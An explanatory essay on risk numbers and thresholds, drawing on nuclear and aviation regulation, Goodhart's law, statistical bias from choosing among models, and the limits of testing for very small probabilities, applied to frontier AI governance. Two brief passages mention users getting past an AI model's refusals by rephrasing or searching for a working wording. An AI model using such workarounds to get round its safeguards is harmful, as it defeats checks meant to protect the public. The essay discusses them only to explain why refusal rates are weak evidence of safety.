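# Gaming, False Precision and Complacency from Stated Risk Numbers

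## What risk numbers are for and what critics say they do

A risk number is an estimate of how likely a harm is, or a limit on how likely a regulator or company will allow it to be. People who certify aircraft, license nuclear plants and supervise banks use these numbers, and some researchers want the companies that build the most capable AI systems to use them too. The numbers let people compare dangers and debate whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Critics say that organisations adjust their estimates until they fit the target, that the numbers imply knowledge nobody has, and that people stop worrying once they have met the target.

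### Estimates, thresholds and capabilities

A risk estimate is a stated probability or expected size of harm. It may come from accident records, a model or somebody's judgment. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a worker in Great Britain, whose yearly risk of a fatal accident at work is less than 1 in 100,000. The estimate has to include both the likelihood and the effect, since 1 in 100,000 means little unless the reader knows what the harm is.

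A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a well-known example from 1988 American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two limits, which appear in its consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable".

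Comparing aviation's billionth with the nuclear millionth doesn't show that aviation is a thousand times stricter, because the figures use different units. The aviation limit is per flight hour, so an airliner that flew 3,000 hours in a year at exactly that limit would have about a 3 in a million chance of such a failure that year. The aviation figure also counts failures of an aircraft, while the nuclear ones count the death of one particular person.

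Both British figures come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which based them on comparisons with everyday risks. HSE found that the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. It judged that a member of the public should bear at most a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000, from any one large plant, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million a year was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, and HSE thought that a risk of this size does not change how people behave. Michael Barnes, who ran the public inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, had proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it thought they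 could broadly achieve it. These figures are judgments, informed by statistics, about what risks people will tolerate, and could not have been derived from studies of reactors alone.

Instead of risk numbers, AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gives an example from Meta, "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that ability could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold is not necessarily dangerous because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, the harm also depends on who can use it, what they want and how well society has prepared. Thresholds are appealing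 because testers can examine a model's ability in biology far more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. But a threshold doesn't include a probability, so an outsider cannot tell from the threshold alone how much risk the developer has accepted.

### The duty between the limits

The two British nuclear limits differ by a factor of a hundred, and a plant whose neighbours run a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 falls between them. Although the plant meets the upper limit, British law still requires its operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE explained that an operator just under the upper limit must make a considerable effort even for a marginal reduction, while near the lower limit it may not be worth spending anything.

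ALARP is therefore partly a defence against complacency. For hazards such as radiation, HSE said it wanted employers to do better than the fixed standard, "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable".

A dispute in the United States partly shows what the duty adds to a number alone. In mid-2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop the American counterpart, ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), and rely on dose limits. In *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*, Frazin (2026) reports that supporters consider limits alone less subjective, while a critic warned that exposures now well below the limits could rise to them without penalty. The principle does require subjective judgment. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist interviewed by Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old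 radiation safety rule*, thought it was a fair idea but had in practice pushed companies into ever stricter measures, because nobody could settle what "reasonable" meant.

British reformers make a similar complaint. A government-commissioned review, quoted in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, says ALARP "sometimes functions as a ratchet that demands ever-lower risk levels". The review proposes replacing the test of gross disproportion with one of plain proportionality. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that a judge had already called the gross disproportion test an unjustified gloss on the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the UK Government promised an expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the framework. If the reviewers are right, people in the nuclear industry have sometimes kept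 reducing risk after getting below the limit instead of relaxing. But they did so because they had a legal duty beyond meeting the number, and a company that adopts a number without that duty has no reason to expect the same.

### Why some researchers want numbers for AI

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on harm targets what society cares about, whereas a limit on capability may catch a harmless ability and miss a harmful one. They say a common unit, such as expected deaths, would help a developer see whether it is spending sensibly across biological and cyber risks. Setting the limit in advance ties the estimate to a decision and makes it harder to see an estimate first and then call it acceptable. It also leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, so regulators don't have to write today's methods into law. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to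 decide alone, so companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also reports that most AI risk estimates are qualitative, and that when developers do give numbers, these often come from consulting experts because there is little historical data.

### Gaming, false precision and complacency

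The critics' charges describe different problems, though critics often conflate them, and evidence for one charge may not support another.

Gaming means meeting a target by changing the estimate, the method or the definition, without reducing the risk. Suppose a hazardous job at a nuclear site exposes a neighbour to a 1 in 6,000 risk of death, which breaks the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the operator does half the job in December and half in January, the risk in each calendar year is 1 in 12,000. The plant then complies, although the neighbour's total risk is unchanged. ONR, the regulator, tells its inspectors to look out for safety cases that stretch or shorten an activity simply to bring down the annual figure. The warning suggests that ONR thinks someone might try this, but it isn't evidence of how often anyone does.

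AI leaves more room for gaming because so much of the estimate is judgment. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, concede that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". They argue for fixing the threshold in advance so that a company can't adjust it to suit itself, but they acknowledge that this gives the company more reason to adjust the estimate instead. A low estimate doesn't prove gaming, since the risk may really be low or the estimator may have made an honest mistake. Proving it requires independent evidence of the risk, such as a count of what later happened or a second estimate from someone with nothing to gain.

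False precision means stating a figure more exactly or more confidently than the evidence allows, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The 1988 version of HSE's document put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million a year, then widened the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for things that the analysts could not quantify. HSE stated this tenfold range openly and warned readers that all such figures were "unavoidably broad estimates". It would be false precision if someone later quoted only the 1 in a million figure. To test whether stated figures are falsely precise, researchers have to compare them with outcomes, or at least find out how far competent people disagree when they estimate the same risk separately.

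Complacency is reduced vigilance or effort because someone has declared a risk acceptable. This criticism can hold even if the estimate is accurate, because it concerns what people do afterwards, such as inspecting less, investigating fewer odd readings, or no longer asking for money for safety.

Regulators sometimes intend to stop seeking improvements once a risk number is reached. In the consultation document that accompanies its draft principles, ONR (2026) proposes to rename its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators" and to call the lower limit a "regulatory focus level". It says that the level is not a target for operators, but that inspectors should seek no further improvement once a plant has reached it. This is a defensible use of a regulator's time, because pursuing tiny risks at one site leaves inspectors less time for bigger ones elsewhere. Calling it complacency would require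 showing that effort fell further than the true risk justified. Under the draft principles, ONR will hold back only if the estimate is credible. This condition matters because an estimate that was gamed, or made honestly but with too much confidence, would lead inspectors to stop seeking improvements where they were needed.

The remedies can also conflict. The obvious way to avoid false precision is to give a range instead of a single figure, but if the range straddles the threshold, an interested party can pick whichever end suits them.

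A related worry is compliance theatre, meaning safety paperwork that satisfies a requirement but does not affect decisions. It differs from gaming because the numbers may be calculated honestly. An engineer may do a careful analysis and the regulator may file it, but managers may still do what they had already planned. British nuclear operators must write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its stated use. ONR, the nuclear regulator, reminds them that producing one "does not by itself ensure the safety of an installation", since somebody also has to carry out what it requires. Detecting compliance theatre would require finding out whether any decision would have been different without the document, and few organisations keep records that would show this.

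### Compared with what

AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable whether or not they state a number. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already do this implicitly every time they release a model. In their example, a company that releases a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses it to acquire a biological weapon.

The nuclear industry went through a period like this. Until the late 1980s, HSE recalled, people tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts, and some experts said openly that public discussion only provoked objections. Nuclear stations were operating, so somebody was judging their risks tolerable, but outsiders had no figure to dispute.

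The alternative to a stated number is usually an unstated judgment, so each criticism of numbers should be tested by whether they do worse than that. Unstated judgments can also be biased. A manager who wants to launch can call a risk "low" as easily as an analyst can shade a probability, and more safely, because nobody can later check "low" against what happened. People can become complacent without a number, too. However, an unstated judgment does not look more reliable than it is, and it gives people no fixed threshold to aim just below.

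Another weakness of judgments without a common unit is that nobody can add them up. The Frontier Model Forum describes "risk creep", in which developers ask only how much risk their own model adds to what is already out there. Each addition looks small and crosses no threshold, but together they may be large. Numbers would let someone total the additions, but they would not solve the problem on their own, since a developer can still set a numerical limit that applies only to its own increment.

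### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A theorist can use a model of incentives to work out when someone who both writes the estimate and gains from a low one has reason to understate the risk, but cannot use any such model to determine how many people do so or by how much.

Track records, which compare forecasts with what later happened, are most relevant to false precision. They work well for common events but badly for rare ones, which may not happen for decades. When a forecast turns out too low, the record alone is not enough to tell whether the forecaster cheated or made a mistake.

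Evidence about motives and mechanisms has to come from case reports, such as the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Investigators can question witnesses, read memos and trace how a figure passed through an organisation. But inquiries follow disasters, and organisations that used the same sort of figure without an accident don't get one. Even a very convincing case is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

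Field data cover many organisations with real money at stake, such as banks that calculate their own risk under rules that reward a low answer. But one bank's figures may be lower than another's for innocent reasons, which are hard to rule out. Experimenters can address this by randomly assigning people to different rules, which gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect. However, their subjects are often students playing for small sums for about an hour, and an engineer with a launch date and a career to protect may behave better or worse than they do.

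## Why a target can distort the estimate: the theory

### From monetary policy to a general law

The idea that a target can spoil the measure behind it comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the count that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and national income had broken down, most severely for the counts chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and says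 he never expected people to use it seriously.

Even this original case doesn't show how much damage the targets did. In *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, Goodhart (1992) said that economists mainly blamed financial innovation for the breakdowns, that some of them had exaggerated how reliable the relationships had been, and that nobody could divide the blame accurately. He also thought some governments had overreacted by deciding that the money supply contained no useful information. He said that falling growth in money and credit had recently given good warning of a long recession, which suggests that a measure that fails as a target may still be worth watching.

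The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin and that her version is more general than Goodhart's. It is also stronger, because it allows no exceptions, while Goodhart described a tendency. Goodhart's wording is the safer guide for risk estimates, which can get worse under pressure without becoming useless.

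Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, noticed the problem independently of Goodhart and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), before him. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. American police departments, for example, came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Officers could do this by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupted the statistic. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to extra burglaries, perhaps including some he hadn't committed, which corrupted the justice system. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. His law adds to Goodhart's by implying that a risk target could harm the safety work as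 well as the estimate.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often lump together. In the paper's hypothetical, a regulator has a goal, such as safety, but can observe only a proxy for it, such as a risk estimate, and approves whatever scores well enough on the proxy.

In the regressional variant, the estimate equals the truth plus random error. Suppose 100 plants are equally dangerous and their engineers make honest errors in both directions. The ten plants with the lowest estimates will look safest only because their engineers underestimated the risk. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because any inexact measure produces it.

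In the extremal variant, the estimate works well over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. Suppose a cooling pump fails in 1 emergency in 1,000, and a flood disables every pump in 1 emergency in 100,000. An engineer who ignores the flood will be almost exactly right about a plant with one pump. If the operator adds two more pumps to reach a demanding target, the same calculation gives 1 in a billion (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000), but the true figure is about 1 in 100,000 because a flood would disable all three. The operator has made the plant safer, but has also moved it into a range where the calculation is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

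The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. An AI developer might estimate the risk of misuse from how often its model answers a fixed list of dangerous questions, and then train the model to refuse those questions. The estimate will fall, but if users can still get the answers by rephrasing, the risk has hardly changed, although the developer may sincerely believe it has.

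The adversarial variant requires a second party with different aims, such as a company that wants approval more than it wants an accurate figure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A company can similarly exploit how a regulator divides up risks. Koessler and colleagues report that American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. The rules now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The change was meant to simplify licensing, but it also removes the extra allowance a company could gain under separate limits by describing one hazard as two.

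Only the adversarial variant involves someone working against the regulator. With the other three, people who are trying to get the estimate right can still produce one that is too low.

### How honest errors make low estimates too low

In the regressional variant, errors in both directions cancel out across all systems but not among the systems with low reported numbers, which makes the effect easy to underrate.

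Risks vary so widely that it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms. A risk of 1 in 10,000 has a logarithm of -4, and a risk ten times smaller, 1 in 100,000, has a logarithm of -5. Suppose that the logarithm of the true risk, across all the systems a regulator might see, follows a bell curve with a mean of -4 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the systems then have a true risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the errors in the estimated logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth, and that the estimates are too high as often as too low.

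Now a company reports a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000, or -5. The system may be that safe, or it may be a more ordinary one whose error made it look safer. Ordinary systems are more common, so the second explanation deserves a lot of weight. In this example the true risks and the errors are equally spread out, so the best guess is halfway between the average system and the report, at -4.5. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.7 (the square root of one half).

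So even though nobody cheated, the median true risk is about 3 times the reported figure, or 1 in 32,000. The mean is about 12 times the reported figure, or 1 in 8,400, because a minority of much more dangerous systems raise it. The mean is the relevant number for a regulator estimating expected deaths. There is a 76% chance that the true risk exceeds the reported figure.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how accurate the estimates are:

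| Typical error in an estimate | Median true risk, compared with the report | Mean true risk, compared with the report | Chance that the true risk is higher than reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 61% |
| Factor of 3 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 67% |
| Factor of 10 | 3.2 times | 12 times | 76% |

A threshold has the same effect on a whole group of systems. If the regulator in the example (with errors of a factor of ten) approves every system with an estimate of 1 in 100,000 or lower, about 24% of systems will pass, and about 55% of those will have a true risk above the threshold.

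*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, describes this as probably the easiest variant to beat and advises "just use Bayes!" That means combining the estimate with what one already knows about similar systems, as the example did. The regulator could also demand a safety margin, a gap between the calculated risk and the threshold to allow for what the calculation misses. The company would have to report a risk of 1 in a million for the median true risk to be 1 in 100,000, and about 1 in 14 million for the mean true risk to be 1 in 100,000. Manheim and Garrabrant say the effect "cannot be avoided", which is compatible with this because the regulator can correct for the error on average but still can't tell which systems' estimates are too low by chance.

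The correction requires knowing how dangerous such systems usually are and how far off estimates usually are. A regulator of a mature industry may have a fair idea of both, but new AI systems have few past incidents from which to work out either.

Doing without numbers wouldn't solve this problem. A manager who approves the projects that feel safest is also selecting for errors of judgment, and will also be disappointed on average. Without numerical estimates, though, nobody can calculate a margin to allow for those errors.

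### How a company can pick a low estimate without lying

A company that wants a low figure can get one without falsifying anything. Suppose experts can defend five different models of the same risk, and the models' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 as before. The company runs all five and reports the lowest result. The lowest of five such errors averages -1.16, so the company understates its risk about 15-fold (averaging on the logarithmic scale).

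This matters most for a system that should fail. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000 and the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a company that runs one model has a 16% chance of passing by luck. A company that runs five and picks the lowest estimate has a 58% chance. The average understatement would be a bit under 4-fold with two models and about 35-fold with ten, so the company gains from every additional model it can defend.

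An inspector who examines only the chosen model will find nothing wrong with it, because it is as good as the other four and the bias comes from how the company selected it. If the company had averaged the logarithms of all five results, its estimate would have had no bias and a typical error of a factor of 3 instead of 10. A regulator who insists on seeing every model can calculate this better estimate.

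Real models are rarely independent, because their builders often share data and assumptions. If the models' errors had a correlation of one half, the understatement would fall from about 15-fold to between 6- and 7-fold. But a company may have many more than five choices, counting smaller ones such as which years of data to include and which failures to leave out. Banks that calculate their own risk face a similar temptation.

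### Work that the number leaves out

Under Campbell's law, a target can also damage the activity it is meant to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the standard economic account of how this happens. They consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers based on test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test.

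In the model, the worker divides effort between tasks, and each extra hour on one task makes hours on the others harder. If the employer pays for the measured task, the worker moves effort to it from the others. If an extra unit of effort on the measured task is worth A to the employer, an extra unit on the unmeasured task is worth B, and each extra unit on the first displaces D units from the second, then the best rate of reward for the measured task is proportional to A − (B × D). If A is 1, B is 2 and D is 0.4, the best rate is a fifth of what it would be if the unmeasured task were worth nothing to the employer. If D is 0.5, the best rate is zero, and if D is higher, the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. The best rate also falls as the measure gets noisier, if the worker dislikes an uncertain income.

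Holmstrom and Milgrom go further in a second example, about a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. Because the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder put all effort into speed, so the best contract is a fixed fee. This result depends on their assumption that the builder is willing to do some decent work without a bonus.

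Their argument applies fairly directly to risk estimates, though they were not writing about them. A calculated risk falls when engineers add a backup that the model counts. It may not fall when they investigate a strange reading or listen to a worried technician, because the model includes neither. A manager whose bonus depends on the calculated figure has a reason to move staff from such work to adding backups. The plant may then become more dangerous even if the figure is calculated honestly.

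However, the result reverses if effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that D is then negative and the employer should reward the measured task more. That could well be true of risk calculations, since an engineer who has to list all the ways a plant can fail will probably notice faults that nobody had asked about. The theory can't show which effect is larger at a particular plant.

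Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving hard-to-measure tasks to different people, with weaker incentives. A company could let one team work towards the risk target and pay another a flat salary to look for whatever the first team's model omits. They warn that employers can't always separate tasks this way, since a builder, for example, can't leave attention to detail to someone else.

### When the threshold becomes a stopping point

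When a plant must meet a risk limit to be approved, a small improvement that brings it under the limit earns approval, but further improvement, however large, earns nothing more. A company that cares only about approval will therefore reduce the risk until it is barely under the limit and then stop.

Suppose that 100 people live near a plant and each has a yearly risk of death just under the limit of 1 in 10,000. A £50,000 valve would halve that risk, preventing 0.1 deaths on average over 20 years. If society is willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death, the valve is worth £200,000. A company that only has to meet the limit won't buy it, but ALARP would require the purchase, because the cost is less than the benefit and so cannot be grossly disproportionate to it.

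ALARP is meant to keep a company reducing risk even below the limit, but the company can weaken that duty by gaming the risk estimate, because the valve's benefit is calculated from the same estimate. If the company has understated the risk 15-fold by choosing among models, the valve appears to be worth only about £13,000, and the company can start to argue that the £50,000 cost is grossly disproportionate.

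### Is it worse to bend the estimate or the threshold?

Koessler and colleagues concede that fixing a threshold in advance moves the pressure onto the estimate, so it may not leave anyone better off. A company that used to make excuses about what risk is acceptable may now bias its risk estimates instead.

A company might honestly estimate its system's risk at 1 in 1,000. With no threshold, it can publish that figure, call it acceptable and launch, and outsiders who see the figure can object. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the company must either make the system safer or understate the risk 10-fold to launch. If it understates the risk and gets away with it, the threshold has made things worse, because the company still launches and the public no longer has the honest figure. If an auditor would catch any understatement greater than 3-fold, the company has to reduce the risk or hold the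 system back.

So whether the threshold helps depends on whether a company over the limit can lower its estimate enough to pass without anyone noticing. Companies slightly over will usually manage it, but a decent audit will stop those far over, which are the companies that matter most.

Estimates are also easier to audit than a company's reasons for accepting a risk. An inspector can rerun a model, ask which other models the company tried, or hire someone else to estimate the same risk, but can't prove that the company was wrong to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, because that is a judgment about values. Koessler and colleagues recommend checks on estimates, including more, and more diverse, outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different person. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate how much an AI system helps with the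 idea, with acquiring the material, and with producing and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total. But it works only if the assessors are independent of the company, because if five assessors each halve the estimate for their step, the combined estimate will be 32 times too low.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that auditing each estimate would take regulators a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators might have to produce their own estimates. Goodhart raised the possibility that authorities want to show that their targets are being met, and so may go easy on people they can see manipulating the figures. For example, a regulator who has publicly promised a risk below 1 in 10,000 may not want to find that it is 1 in 1,000.

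Another way to relieve the pressure is to make less depend on the number. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or run further tests, instead of automatically blocking a launch. A company has less reason to distort its estimate when the consequences are milder. But the number may then stop mattering. Britain kept an official target for a narrow measure of the money supply through the late 1980s, but Goodhart called it "pure lip service" and could not identify any decision since 1985 in which it had played a significant part.

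On balance, a threshold fixed in advance looks like an improvement if independent people can see all the models and make their own estimates. But if the company calculates the risk privately and publishes only the result, the threshold may well be worse than having no threshold.

### What the theory has to assume

These arguments depend on assumptions that the slogan leaves out. The adversarial variant requires that the person making the estimate gains from a low figure, has some discretion over it, and doesn't expect to suffer if it is wrong. A company that would go bankrupt after an accident has a good reason to want accurate estimates, at least for its own use. The bias can also be upward, since a safety team whose budget grows with the estimated risk has an incentive to overestimate it.

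The arithmetic also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, which makes huge errors very rare. Under that assumption, a lower report is always somewhat reassuring. In the main example, each 10-fold drop in the reported risk lowers the median true risk about 3-fold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a measure further can become useless or even harmful, depending on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If a few risk models are wrong by factors of a million, the lowest estimates will come mostly from those models, and a regulator who favours low estimates will favour the worst analysis.

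The theory does not give the size of the effect in practice. Changing the typical error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10 raised the mean true risk from 1.5 times the reported figure to 12 times, and theory alone cannot establish which error is realistic for a particular industry. It also cannot establish how many companies run five models and report the lowest estimate.

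## How much a very small probability can be trusted

The evidence on how wrong low risk estimates usually are begins with what anyone can learn from a system that hasn't failed yet.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would lead to n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the risk could therefore still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

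The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster on the 25th flight. At 95% confidence, those 24 flights could not rule out a risk as high as about 12% per flight. They were also weak evidence for telling a moderate risk from a tiny one. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk per flight would have had a 79% chance of completing all 24 safely, compared with over 99.9% for a shuttle with a 1 in 100,000 risk.

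The 12% is the highest risk that the record does not rule out, so a best guess would be lower. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for someone who initially knows nothing about the chance of success. After n successes in n attempts, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 24 successful flights, the chance of failure on the next one is therefore 1 in 26.

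Both calculations assume that future trials will resemble past ones. If a model refused all 3,000 dangerous requests its developer sent, that would show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for requests of the same kind. But it would be weak evidence about how the model would respond to a user who spends a week looking for a wording that works.

### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered life-critical software required to have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission. A program that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. A tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

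Such requirements can make sense. Littlewood and Strigini point out that one catastrophic failure per billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they also conclude that testing alone cannot practically show that a program meets such a requirement. Someone with no prior opinion who sees a program run for a year without failing should give even odds that it will run for another year without failing. To give even odds for a billion hours, that person would need to see a billion hours without failure. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds for a million must more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

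One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug that only more testing would reveal.

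Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. For a program that handles one input a second, this is about a 1 in 100 million chance of failure per hour. If the versions don't fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the hourly chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's version fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. Testing is also a poor way to find shared failures. If they happened once in 10 million hours, 100 years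 of testing would probably reveal none.

The limit is looser for systems that rarely have to act. If a program handles one input a day and a tester can run ten inputs a second, the expected test time for the same requirement falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps much, because slow systems usually take longer over each input. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by testing, but still highly recommends such testing for the most critical software.

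These results concern what people can know beforehand, but some complex systems turn out to be very reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can add confidence that testing can't. But as Littlewood and Strigini note, the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

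### When the argument itself may be wrong

If testing can't support a very small probability, the figure has to come from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much difference this makes. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for the estimate is sound. X can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. The chance of each combination is the chance that the argument is in that state, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Adding the two gives

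P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only the risk of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), which makes the total risk about a thousand times the reported figure.

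Nearly all of that total comes from the second term. Even if the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, or concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a risk analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned even smaller probabilities, below 1 in 10⁴⁰, at a conference. Such a figure may be correct within a theory, but treating it as the chance that the event will happen would be false precision.

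Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to gauge how often careful arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound, because a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. The estimate is a loose guide to safety reports, which may get more or less checking than an ordinary paper. But serious errors do occur in high-stakes work. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

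The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and the total depends heavily on it. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be only 2 in a billion, and the report would have been nearly right. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing overconfidence than for producing a replacement figure. Ord and colleagues apply it this way to the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The experiment would then be acceptable only if the risk of destroying the Earth, given a flawed argument, were below 0.15%. They say anyone who relies on so low a figure should give reasons for it.

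The safety argument for an older accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, did contain a serious flaw that experts initially missed. An influential analysis put the chance that the collider would produce a dangerous form of matter at below 2 in a billion per year. The reasoning took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the argument about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument relied on the Earth having survived similar collisions that happen naturally in space. The machine had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence, since nobody would be here to observe the outcome if it had been destroyed. Correcting the flaw did not raise the estimated risk, which they put at below 1 in a trillion per year.

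Doubt about the argument behind a stated risk of one in a billion should raise the estimate, because nearly any other figure would be higher. If the stated risk were 1 in 3, the same doubt could mean that the risk is either higher or lower. Ord and colleagues argue that the estimate should rise even if they are probably wrong about safety reports. In their example, even if there is a 90% chance that people should take such reports at face value, the remaining 10% brings the total risk to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

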